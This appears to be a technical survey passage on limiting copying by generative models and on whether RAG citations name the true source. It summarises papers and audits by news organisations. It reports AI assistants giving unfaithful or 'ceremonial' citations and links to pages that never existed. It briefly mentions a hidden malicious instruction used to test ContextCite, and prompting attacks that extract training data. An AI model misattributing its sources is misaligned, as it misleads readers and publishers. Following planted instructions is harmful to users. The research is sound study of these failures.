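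If a work appears in at most $m$ training items, splitting the data into $m+1$ parts guarantees that at least one part lacks it. But many of the pictures that Stable Diffusion reproduced had at least 100 near-duplicates, which could require 101 models, each trained on about 1% of the data. Vyas and colleagues also suggest grouping similar works, or works by the same author, so that all the copies are in one part, but this requires finding the copies first.

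They tested the approach on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. They added many copies of two extra pictures, one picture to each half of the training data, until the copies made up about 2% of the data. Calculating the smaller of the two half-models' probabilities for every possible picture isn't feasible, so they instead filtered pictures generated by a model trained on all the data. The filter rejected any picture to which this model gave more than $2^{500}$ times the probability that at least one of the half-models gave it. It rejected 3.5% of the pictures, and they found no copies among 2,000 that passed.

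Even at this size, a safe model's chance of generating one particular picture exactly is only about $2^{-7680}$. Multiplying that by the factor of $2^{500}$ still limits the chance of an exact copy to less than $2^{-7000}$. This limit doesn't cover near-copies, of which there are vastly more.

### Copying that the definition permits

Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can be near access-free and still let people recover its training data word for word. In one proof, which relies on sending many prompts, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The actual model answers prompt number $j$ with the $j$th binary digit of its training data. The safe model would give the same answer half the time, so $k$ is only 1. Anyone who sends enough prompts can write down the whole training set. A smaller $k$ slows this down but doesn't prevent it.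 With $k = 0.1$, the model can give the correct digit 53.6% of the time, and several thousand repeats of each prompt would reveal it.

The other proof uses a single prompt that describes a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. In Cohen's example, the prompt asks for rhyming advice about proceeding in life, and the model replies with Dr Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Suppose $q_1$ has memorized the book and always answers this prompt with it, while $q_2$, trained without the book, has a one in a million chance of producing it. The smaller of the two probabilities is one in a million for the book and zero for everything else. Dividing these values by their sum makes the copy certain.

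This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $Z$ is one in a million for this prompt and $k$ is about 20 bits. But the two-model construction gives a different $k$ for each prompt, so a developer who measures $k$ on ordinary prompts could easily miss the dangerous ones.

These models are artificial, since Cohen builds them by attaching a lookup table of training works to an ordinary model. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. But there is some experimental evidence of the weakness. Cohen discusses an attack in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeatedly prompted an image model protected by a similar filter and kept the output closest to a chosen picture. With the picture's original caption, this raised the chance of an infringing image from 0.40% for one attempt to 13.64%. With prompts optimised for the attack, the chance rose from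 8.52% to 77.36%. Their filter accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### Why copyright doesn't reduce to privacy

Near access-freeness resembles guarantees from privacy research, which limit how much one person's data can change a result. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that limiting influence in this way is the wrong aim for copyright law, which encourages later authors to draw on earlier works. They consider such guarantees both too strict and too lenient.

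The guarantees are too strict because they limit every kind of influence, including lawful kinds. Anyone may use works whose copyright has expired, as well as the facts, ideas and methods in works that are still protected. In *Baker v. Selden*, the US Supreme Court allowed Baker to publish a book on an improved book-keeping system that drew heavily on Selden's charts and examples. The law also permits some copying of protected expression. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied substantial parts of the lyrics and sound of "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the court found no infringement because their song was a parody. A limit on the original song's influence would restrict the parody as much as a pirated copy.

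A developer might try to fix this by choosing a safe model that has learned from the song but produces only lawful parodies of it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this is difficult because the final model must also stay close to the safe models for all the other works. If one of those has learned nothing from the song, it will almost never produce the parody, so the final model can't produce it often either.

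The guarantees are too lenient because a model can learn protected expression from sources other than the original. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made 16 portraits from the photograph. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if the developer had removed the photograph from the training data and Warhol's use had been lawful.

Cohen also cites an objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who point out that copiers cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that the argument about access would fail in court. If near access-freeness offers any legal protection, it does so by making substantially similar outputs unlikely.

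Cohen accepts the wider objection that no formula can replace copyright law, but argues that an overly strict guarantee can still prevent infringement, even though it rules out some lawful outputs. Because an overly lenient guarantee can't prevent infringement, any useful guarantee has to deal with derivatives and copies elsewhere in the data.

### Clean-room copyright protection

Cohen's alternative is named after clean-room design, an engineering practice for making a compatible product without copying a rival's. A company gives its engineers a description of what the rival's product does but doesn't let them see the product itself. Any similarity in what they build then arises independently.

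The clean room for a copyrighted work $c$ is an imaginary setting in which the developer trains the model by the same procedure, but on data without $c$ or anything derived from it. The same user works with this model in the same way, and may send any number of prompts, edit the results and use outside knowledge. Cohen calls a user $\beta$-blameless if, for each work $c$, the user has a chance of at most $\beta$ in the clean room for $c$ of producing something substantially similar to $c$, or to any copyrighted work that contributed nothing to the training data. A training procedure is $(\kappa, \beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has a chance of at most $\kappa$ of copying any copyrighted work with the real model.

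This definition covers both of the earlier attacks, because it applies to what a user produces after all their prompts, including prompts based on a work's ideas. It doesn't protect someone who pastes in a novel and asks for it back, since that person would copy in the clean room too.

Cohen proves that differential privacy can meet this definition. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one item and any set $S$ of possible models,

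$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training. It is a stronger condition than near access-freeness because it limits what anyone can learn from the weights about the training data. The same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ apply whatever a user does with the finished model, so extra prompts don't weaken the guarantee.

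The proof also needs what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. It may contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. Removing everything derived from one work then changes at most one item. By the definition above, a user whose chance of copying the work is $\beta$ in the clean room has a chance of at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$ in reality. Adding this up over the $N$ copyrighted works behind the training data, and adding $\beta$ for all other works, gives

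$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\,\beta + N\delta$$

Duplicates quickly weaken this bound. With ten copies of a work, the inequality applies ten times and the multiplier becomes $e^{10\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the multiplier is about 148 for one copy and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for ten.

Because the limit sums over all works, it is weak for large datasets even without duplicates. With $\varepsilon = 5$, 200,000 works and a negligible $\delta$, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a $\beta$ of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million for this case, which doesn't fit the formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a $\beta$ between one in a million and one in a billion. The limit on the overall risk is 3% at one in a billion, but above 100%, and therefore useless, at one in a million. With 20,000 works and a $\beta$ of one in a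 billion, the limit is 0.3%.

Cohen thinks it is feasible but expensive to build a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, and hopeless to build one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. The method is therefore more promising for fine-tuning, although the model being fine-tuned may already have memorized works from its earlier training. The noise can also reduce quality, as it did in Yu and colleagues' comparison of LoRAs.

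Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen strongly believes that people can avoid being unduly influenced by works they know, but has no proof. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule: when copying happens, the company that provides the model pays if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could settle that by examining the data.

### Combining models during generation

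Nobody can calculate the smaller of two probabilities for every possible text, so Vyas and colleagues also combined two small language models one token at a time. For their larger models, the average $k$ was 0.23 bits per token, compared with about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the next token. If these averages held throughout a 50-token passage, a safe model would have a chance of roughly $2^{-161}$ of producing it, and the combined model's chance would be at most $2^{11}$ times that.

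But averages over ordinary text are least reliable for memorized passages, where the two models disagree most. Suppose $q_1$ has memorized a novel and gives the next correct word a probability of 0.99, while $q_2$ gives it 0.3 because the word is a sensible guess. If all the other words count as one alternative, the smaller values are 0.3 for the correct word and 0.01 for the alternative. The combined model then picks the correct word with a probability of 0.3/0.31, or 97%, and the same can happen at the next word. Combining the models token by token ignores the probability of the whole passage, which for 50 such words is only $0.3^{50}$ under $q_2$, or about $7 \times 10^{-27}$.

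Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, address this with a method called CP-Fuse. It keeps track of how probable each model has found the text so far, and chooses the next token from

$$p(y) \propto q_1(y)^{a}\,q_2(y)^{b}$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ change at every step. If the text so far is much more probable under $q_1$, the program shifts weight to $q_2$, sometimes entirely. A passage that only one model has memorized therefore soon loses that model's support.

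To test it, they fine-tuned pairs of models on separate halves of several datasets, of 3,000 examples each, and made 50 passes over the data so that each model would memorize its half. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of training examples. The table gives results for the first half of each dataset. Copying is the average length of exact matches, in characters, for the worst 5% of outputs. The last two columns measure quality on new prompts, as the share of programming problems solved and a fluency score out of 5.

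| Method | Copying, code | Copying, maths abstracts | Copying, stories | Problems solved | Story fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorized this half | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 | 43% | 2.17 |
| Telling the model not to copy | 1,361 | 1,023 | 1,118 | 41% | 2.00 |
| Blocking known ten-token sequences | 165 | 111 | 64 | 32% | 1.70 |
| Fixed combination at each token | 273 | 342 | 37 | 45% | 2.15 |
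| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 | 47% | 2.17 |
| Model trained on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 | 42% | 2.16 |

The last row shows how much overlap occurs without access to the texts. CP-Fuse comes close to that level for stories and abstracts and somewhat less close for code, with no loss of quality. Blocking known sequences often led the model to add spaces or misspell words, which can break a program. The fixed combination left long copies in code and abstracts, as the example with 0.99 and 0.3 suggests.

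CP-Fuse still requires that no protected work appears in both halves of the training data. Abad and colleagues tested it on data that excluded duplicates and real copyrighted books, and they did not establish what happens when protected works are only partly separated.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid splitting the data. They pair an ordinary "risky" model $r$ with a safe model $s$ trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the program stays as close to the risky model as it can without exceeding a limit on its distance from the safe one. The solution is a weighted mixture,

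$$p(y) \propto s(y)^{w}\,r(y)^{1-w}$$

and the program raises $w$ until the mixture meets the limit. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. If the risky model finds parts of the prompt much more probable than the safe model does, the program treats this as a sign of memorization and reduces the early allowance. In their tests, copying usually began near the start of an answer.

The main guarantee limits only the average, so it has the same weakness for rare copies. The allowance also adds up over a long answer. At 1.44 bits per token, one of the settings tested, it reaches 289 bits over 200 tokens. If the program used almost none of it for the first 100 tokens, it would have about 144 bits left over. That would be enough for a memorized passage of at least 40 tokens, at 3.2 bits per token. A second version limits the largest ratio instead of the average. For the same reduction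 in copying, its output was more fluent but less factually accurate.

He and colleagues used passages from 16 copyrighted novels to test copying. They compared methods that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models, averaged over six measures. The table gives each method's best quality at or above that threshold when Llama 3.1 70B was paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion weights. Factual accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that web search results supported.

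| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.00 |
| Blocking known sequences | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap (common words' probabilities come from the safe model) | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Anchored Decoding also had the best scores in five other pairings. Its best factual accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.56 for most of them and 0.48 for the lowest. It made Llama about 1.1 times slower. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because CP-Fuse assumes two equally capable models trained on separate data. Up to a quarter of the extra copying can remain at this level of protection.

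The method can also suppress facts. A large difference between the models may mean that the risky one has memorized a novel, or only that it has learned a rare fact that the safe one hasn't. This illustrates Elkin-Koren and colleagues' objection that such limits are too strict, because copyright doesn't protect facts. A more capable safe model reduces the problem. Other researchers' method, CPR, extends near access-freeness to retrieval.

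### What the developer still has to choose

Each of these limits is relative to a safe model, and the mathematics can't prove that model is safe. As the safe model, a developer could use one trained on the other half of the data, on licensed text, or only on material older than the work. But a licensed collection may still contain blog posts that quote a novel, and Cohen adds that even a licensed derivative can lead a model to copy the original without permission. Checking for either problem requires examining the data.

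The developer also has to decide what counts as one work. Vyas and colleagues count each picture or text separately, because copyright doesn't protect an artist's style. That suits a photograph, but a cartoon character may appear in a hundred training pictures. A safe model trained without one of those pictures has still trained on the other 99 and can draw the character, so the guarantee permits the actual model to draw it too. To cover the character, the developer would have to exclude all hundred pictures from the safe model's training data. The length of the output also matters. Vyas and colleagues suggest that 100 words from a protected work may be acceptable if they are scattered over ten pages, but not if they fall within one 200-word passage.

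Near access-freeness limits only outputs. The two half-models can still contain every work in full, so the guarantee does not protect the works if someone obtains the models' weights.

Finally, no law sets an acceptable value of $k$, so the developer has to decide how much copying to accept. With $k = 10$ and a safe model that copies once in a billion outputs, a service that generates a billion outputs could produce up to about a thousand copies on average.

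## Whether citations in retrieval-based answers name the true source

Near access-freeness limits how often a model copies a work, but it can't be used to trace a particular answer to its source. Many RAG systems seem to identify the source by putting a numbered citation after each claim. The number points to one of the documents the system fetched, which the reader can open and check.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany and the system fetches two documents, one giving Berlin as the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The answer "Berlin" might have no citation. It might cite the nightlife page, which would be wrong because that page doesn't support the claim. It might also cite the page about the capital even though the model took the answer from its weights,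 which would make the citation unfaithful. A faithful citation must name a source that both supports the answer and contributed to it.

Readers can see when a citation is missing, and can discover a wrong one by opening the page. They can't detect an unfaithful citation this way, because the page supports the answer even though the system didn't get the answer from it. This matters little to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, since the page still confirms the answer. It matters more to a publisher who expects credit, to an engineer tracing an error, and to a patient or client who can't judge a medical or legal document and trusts the answer because it cites a source.

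### How a system attaches citations

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it. Others give the model retrieved passages, let it write an answer without citations, and then run a second search to add citations. In both designs, the citations come from the later search, so they can't show what the model used to write the answer.

Many systems instead number the passages and instruct the model to write a bracketed number after each claim it takes from one. The model predicts these citations token by token, like the rest of its answer, and nothing requires the cited passage to be the source of the claim. Fetched pages often repeat facts that were also in the training data, so a model can state a fact it learned in training and then cite a page that happens to agree.

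Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B when it writes such a marker. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated sentence of the same structure. After the answer, they compared the model's score for an opening bracket with its score for a full stop. They then copied the internal activations of one component from one run into the other and calculated how much of the difference this restored:

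$$\frac{\text{gap after copying} - \text{gap with unrelated document}}{\text{gap with relevant document} - \text{gap with unrelated document}}$$

Suppose the bracket scores 4 points higher than the full stop with the relevant document and 4 points lower with the unrelated one, a difference of 8 points between the two cases. If copying a component reduces the deficit from 4 points to 2, it recovers 2 of those 8 points, so the result is 2/8, or 0.25.

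An early layer processes the word "Uganda" in the document, and later layers connect it with "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, yet changing the activation at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activation at the answer was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites largely because the document and the question name the same thing. They also restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components by 20%, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

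This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't trace how the model produced its answers. The document that named Uganda also gave its capital, so matching the name was a reliable way to find the right source in this test. A document that mentioned Uganda without the capital would have been a harder case. The study covered only one model, mostly with one document per question.

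### Citations chosen after the fact

Wallat and colleagues tested a harder case on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it real search-engine queries with five Wikipedia passages each and recorded which phrases in its answers had citations. Then they added one of those phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked again. The phrase alone isn't evidence, so a citation to that document suggests that it was matching words.

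When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). It did so in 57% of cases when the document was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else. These figures cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original phrase, 63% to 70% of the total.

The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, and Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) repeat this in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*. But the figure measures how often a planted phrase led to an unfaithful citation, and it doesn't estimate how many citations are unfaithful when nothing has been planted. The test also assumes that the added phrase doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and Wallat and colleagues didn't examine the model's internal state to check.

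### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues estimate the rate without planting phrases by using counterfactual value substitution, the test outlined at the start. One of their questions is who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*.

1. The model receives the question with five passages. Its answer includes the film's year, 1977, which also appears in the passages.
2. A program replaces 1977 with 1952 everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
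3. The model receives the same question with the altered passages.
4. If the new answer gives 1952, the program labels the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives 1977, the program labels it as coming from memory, meaning the weights. If it gives neither year, the program discards the case.

A program changed the year of a 1977 film to 1952 in the passages given to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model still answered that Jerry Reed played Snowman in the 1977 film, and cited three passages. The year therefore came from the model's weights and not from the cited passages, though the model may have taken the actor's name from them. When the program changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967, again with citations. That date is wrong, but the citations are faithful because the model took the year from the passages.

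Abbas and colleagues asked six open models 800 questions each. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty from the limited number of claims.

| Model | Claims tested | From memory | Rate (95% interval) | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) | 44% | 53% |
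| Qwen 2.5 3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) | 94% | 98% |

In the four larger models, claims from memory carry citations about as often as claims from the passages, so readers can't tell where a claim came from by whether it has a citation. The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, though the intervals for the three largest overlap. Llama's rate is nearly double that of the Qwen model closest in size, so size isn't the only cause.

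The prompt also affected the rate, which for Qwen 2.5 7B was 5.4% with no example answers and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

### What the substitution test measures

The rate depends on how far the program moves the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
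| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is off by two centuries. Another test question asks when the Seljuk Empire began. The program changed 1037 to 1866, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 1037. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence, and they consider the smallest change the closest to a fair test. The lower figures of 4.6% and 8.5% are therefore better estimates for these two models than those in the main table.

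In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen 2.5 14B gave both the altered date and the original one, and warned that the source looked wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it answered 2029, the date in the passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high. The other five models did this six times in total. The table counts these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise Qwen's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

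Three people who didn't know the automatic labels judged 120 of this model's answers. Their majority judgment matched the label in 82.8% of the cases they could decide. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, they thought the answer came from memory, while the program had attributed it to the passages. By their judgment, then, the test undercounts answers from memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

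An earlier version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the program mistakenly altered the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 might have read the year in the heading. The researchers found the mistake when human judges disagreed with the labels. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On two other sets of questions, the rates for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 14.7% to 4.5% and from 16.2% to 2.4%, though the corrected figures are based on only four and three claims. Other experiments that swap names or dates could easily contain the same mistake.

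The word "source" is even harder to apply when the model's weights and the retrieved passages contain the same fact. Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen 2.5 7B the questions without any passages. This table combines their figures.

| | Followed the altered passages | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The 191 claims in the top left each have two sufficient sources, the retrieved passages and what the model learned in training. The model would have used a different date if the passages had given one, so in that sense the answer came from them, but it would have given the same date if the system had retrieved nothing. The photograph that two agencies supply presents the same problem, because removing either copy changes nothing. The substitution test reasonably counts these citations as faithful, but a stricter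 definition would make the rate of unfaithful citations far higher than 8.2%.

### Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim

Developers usually check citations with an entailment model, a network trained to detect whether one text implies another. It can catch a citation to a page that doesn't support the claim. In ordinary use, it cannot detect an unfaithful citation, where the page supports the claim but isn't the source the model used.

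Abbas and colleagues measured how well such a check can tell apart claims a generator made from memory and claims it took from the retrieved passages. They scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The main entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six generators, and three other entailment models did no better overall.

They attribute this to the structural problem that a model picks citations which agree with what it wrote. That can't explain these scores, because the program had removed the original value from the passages, so when an answer gave 1977, the page it cited gave 1952. For Qwen 2.5 7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the value they gave, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. A checker that compared dates properly would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model instead rated the contradicted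 claims as better supported, at 0.33 on average against 0.21.

The experiment therefore also shows that common entailment models can overlook a wrong date in an otherwise matching passage. Better checkers could fix this second weakness, but not the structural problem, which arises when the dates agree.

### Deleting passages

A more direct way to find contributing sources is to delete part of what the model received and see what changes. Leave-one-out deletes one passage at a time and scores passage $j$ by the fall in the log-probability of the claim:

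$$\log P(\text{claim} \mid \text{all passages}) - \log P(\text{claim} \mid \text{all except } j)$$

Unlike removing a training picture, removing a retrieved passage requires no retraining. But the model must run again for each passage removed, or for each sentence if the user wants that much detail.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs by deleting many sentences at once. Their program keeps or deletes each sentence at random, usually 32 times or more, and records the probability $p$ of the original claim each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

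$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is that sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must be between 0 and 1. If a sentence has a score of 3 and the rest of the formula adds up to 1, the claim's probability is 98% with the sentence and 73% without it. The fitting method sets most scores to zero because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences.

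*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out, but the two methods can differ when sentences repeat one another. If two sentences give the same date, deleting either one alone may not change the answer. ContextCite's random deletions remove both about a quarter of the time, which reveals that the pair mattered.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite much as others test training-data attribution, by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and by predicting the effects of random deletions. On three datasets and two models, it matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity and attention-based scores. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a document, ContextCite ranked it the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

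Yet deletion is poor at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages, at least by Abbas and colleagues' labels. They compared ten methods on the same claims, using the same score as before. They also ran ContextCite itself on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it scored 0.51, which is chance level.

| What the method measures | Average score over six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's prediction at the disputed value, with and without passages | 0.79 |
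| The same change over a whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of deleting or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

The 191 claims with two sufficient sources, the passages and the model's memory, help explain this. The model can still give the same date after the passages are deleted, so under deletion these claims appear to come from memory. Replacing the date in the passages changes the answer, so under substitution the same claims appear to come from the passages. The two methods test different changes, so neither is mistaken. Leave-one-out is weaker still when several passages repeat a fact, just as duplicates of a training picture hide its influence.

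Even the best method in the table mainly detects whether the model could already produce a claim without the passages. Among claims that Qwen 2.5 7B could produce that way, the method's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. The method also has the advantage of being given the date to examine. When the researchers had it examine every number in the answer instead, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 in a comparable test.

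A system could use such a score to warn readers about doubtful citations, but most of the warnings would be false. The share of correct warnings never exceeded 45% for any model. If missing an unfaithful citation is $c$ times as bad as a false warning, warnings are worthwhile only when the share of correct ones is above

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, that share is 50%, which no model reached. If a missed citation is three times as bad as the other error, the share falls to 25% and some warnings become worthwhile, mostly for Qwen 2.5 14B.

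### Audits of AI search and news assistants

Missing and wrong citations are easier to count, and journalists have counted them in commercial products. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test by the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

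The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its 200 answers included any sign of uncertainty. Licensing deals did not guarantee accuracy. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a partnership with OpenAI.

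Some tools linked to a copy of an article on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. This denies the original publisher credit, but the citation may still be accurate, because the tool may have fetched the copy. "The true source" can therefore mean either the page that reached the model or the newsroom that wrote the article.

The excerpt task is artificial, as the Tow Center acknowledges, because few users paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it. The researchers also ran each query only once. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), using questions that audiences had asked, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of four assistants, and their journalists graded 2,709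 answers.

| Assistant | Serious sourcing problem | Serious problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall 31% rate of sourcing problems, which would be about 18% without it. The rate also combines several faults. In 42% of Gemini's answers, citations were missing, meaning that no link led to a specific page. In 54%, Gemini made an incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claim. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News but listed five sources, none of them from CBC. No other assistant had this fault in more than 4% of answers.

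All the assistants sometimes cited real pages that didn't contain the claim they were cited for. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them, and the unused ones included an article about a mumps outbreak. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT each produced links to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK pointed out that a dead link to its site could make readers think it had quietly removed a story.

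The wording of the broadcasters' questions may have caused some of these problems. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely give, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. Standards may also have varied between newsrooms, since the share of answers with serious sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another. The broadcasters didn't design the study to explain those differences.

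Among the assistants' answers that the BBC graded, the share with a serious problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The 2025 rates may no longer hold for the assistants of late 2026, which use newer models.

Newer figures on citations are scarce. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the 2025 rates. Other audits from 2026 focus on different faults. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact has started a series of reports on its own benchmark. The first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is about misplaced confidence.

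### What experiments and audits each leave out

Auditors can't count unfaithful citations, because a journalist who finds the claim on the cited page will mark the citation as sound, whether or not the assistant used that page. The 15% figure for Perplexity answers with serious sourcing problems therefore excludes any unfaithful citations that pass this check, and nobody knows how many there are. Auditors also can't see which pages an assistant fetched, so when it gives a wrong link, they can't tell whether the search found the wrong page, the model cited the wrong one of several pages, or the model made up the address.

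The experiments of Abbas and colleagues leave out most parts of a commercial product. Their largest model has 14 billion weights, probably far fewer than leading commercial models. Among the Qwen models, the rate of answering from memory rose with size, which suggests that even larger models might do so more often. But the largest was also the only one that regularly warned about altered dates, so testing more capable models might mainly produce more warnings.

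The substitution test also needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers to the main set of questions had one, but only 17% and 22% did in the other two sets, which called for long explanations and lists. A model may rely on memory far more, or far less, when explaining an election result than when giving a date. Depending on the model, the researchers also had to discard 19% to 24% of cases because the answer gave neither the original number nor its substitute.

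The detection scores require the model's token probabilities, which companies generally don't release, but the substitution test requires only altered passages and the resulting answers. Researchers could already run it by pasting passages into a commercial model's prompt, although this would leave out the company's own search and citation software. The companies could test the whole product. Ozturk and Aydiner, who work for the developer of the system they describe, tried a small version of such a test in September 2026 but didn't complete the rest of what they had planned. All five answers followed the altered source, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

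## How much retrieved material is copied into the output

A RAG system puts every passage it retrieves into the model's input, though it may cite a page the model didn't use. The model can copy a retrieved passage without having memorized it. Image generators that search for pictures can also copy what they retrieve. A user who asks for a lighthouse in a storm may get a new picture or one that closely follows a retrieved photograph.

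### How image generators use retrieved pictures

Three research systems from 2022, retrieval-augmented diffusion, kNN-Diffusion and Re-Imagen, search a collection for the nearest matches to a request and feed them to the generator as an extra input, much like a caption. All three required specially trained models.

Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *ImageRAG*, avoid the special training by using generators that already accept reference pictures:

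1. The generator draws a picture from the prompt alone.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, compares the picture with the prompt and lists any missing concepts.
3. For each missing concept, it writes a detailed caption for a picture that would show it.
4. The program searches 350,000 web pictures for those whose CLIP descriptors best match the caption.
5. The generator draws again, with the prompt and the retrieved pictures as input.

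The method helps most with subjects that the generator can barely draw. On a set of plant and animal species, an automatic score based on GPT's judgements rose from 0.07 to 0.56 for one generator and from 0.07 to 0.31 for another. Much of what makes these species recognisable presumably came from the retrieved picture.

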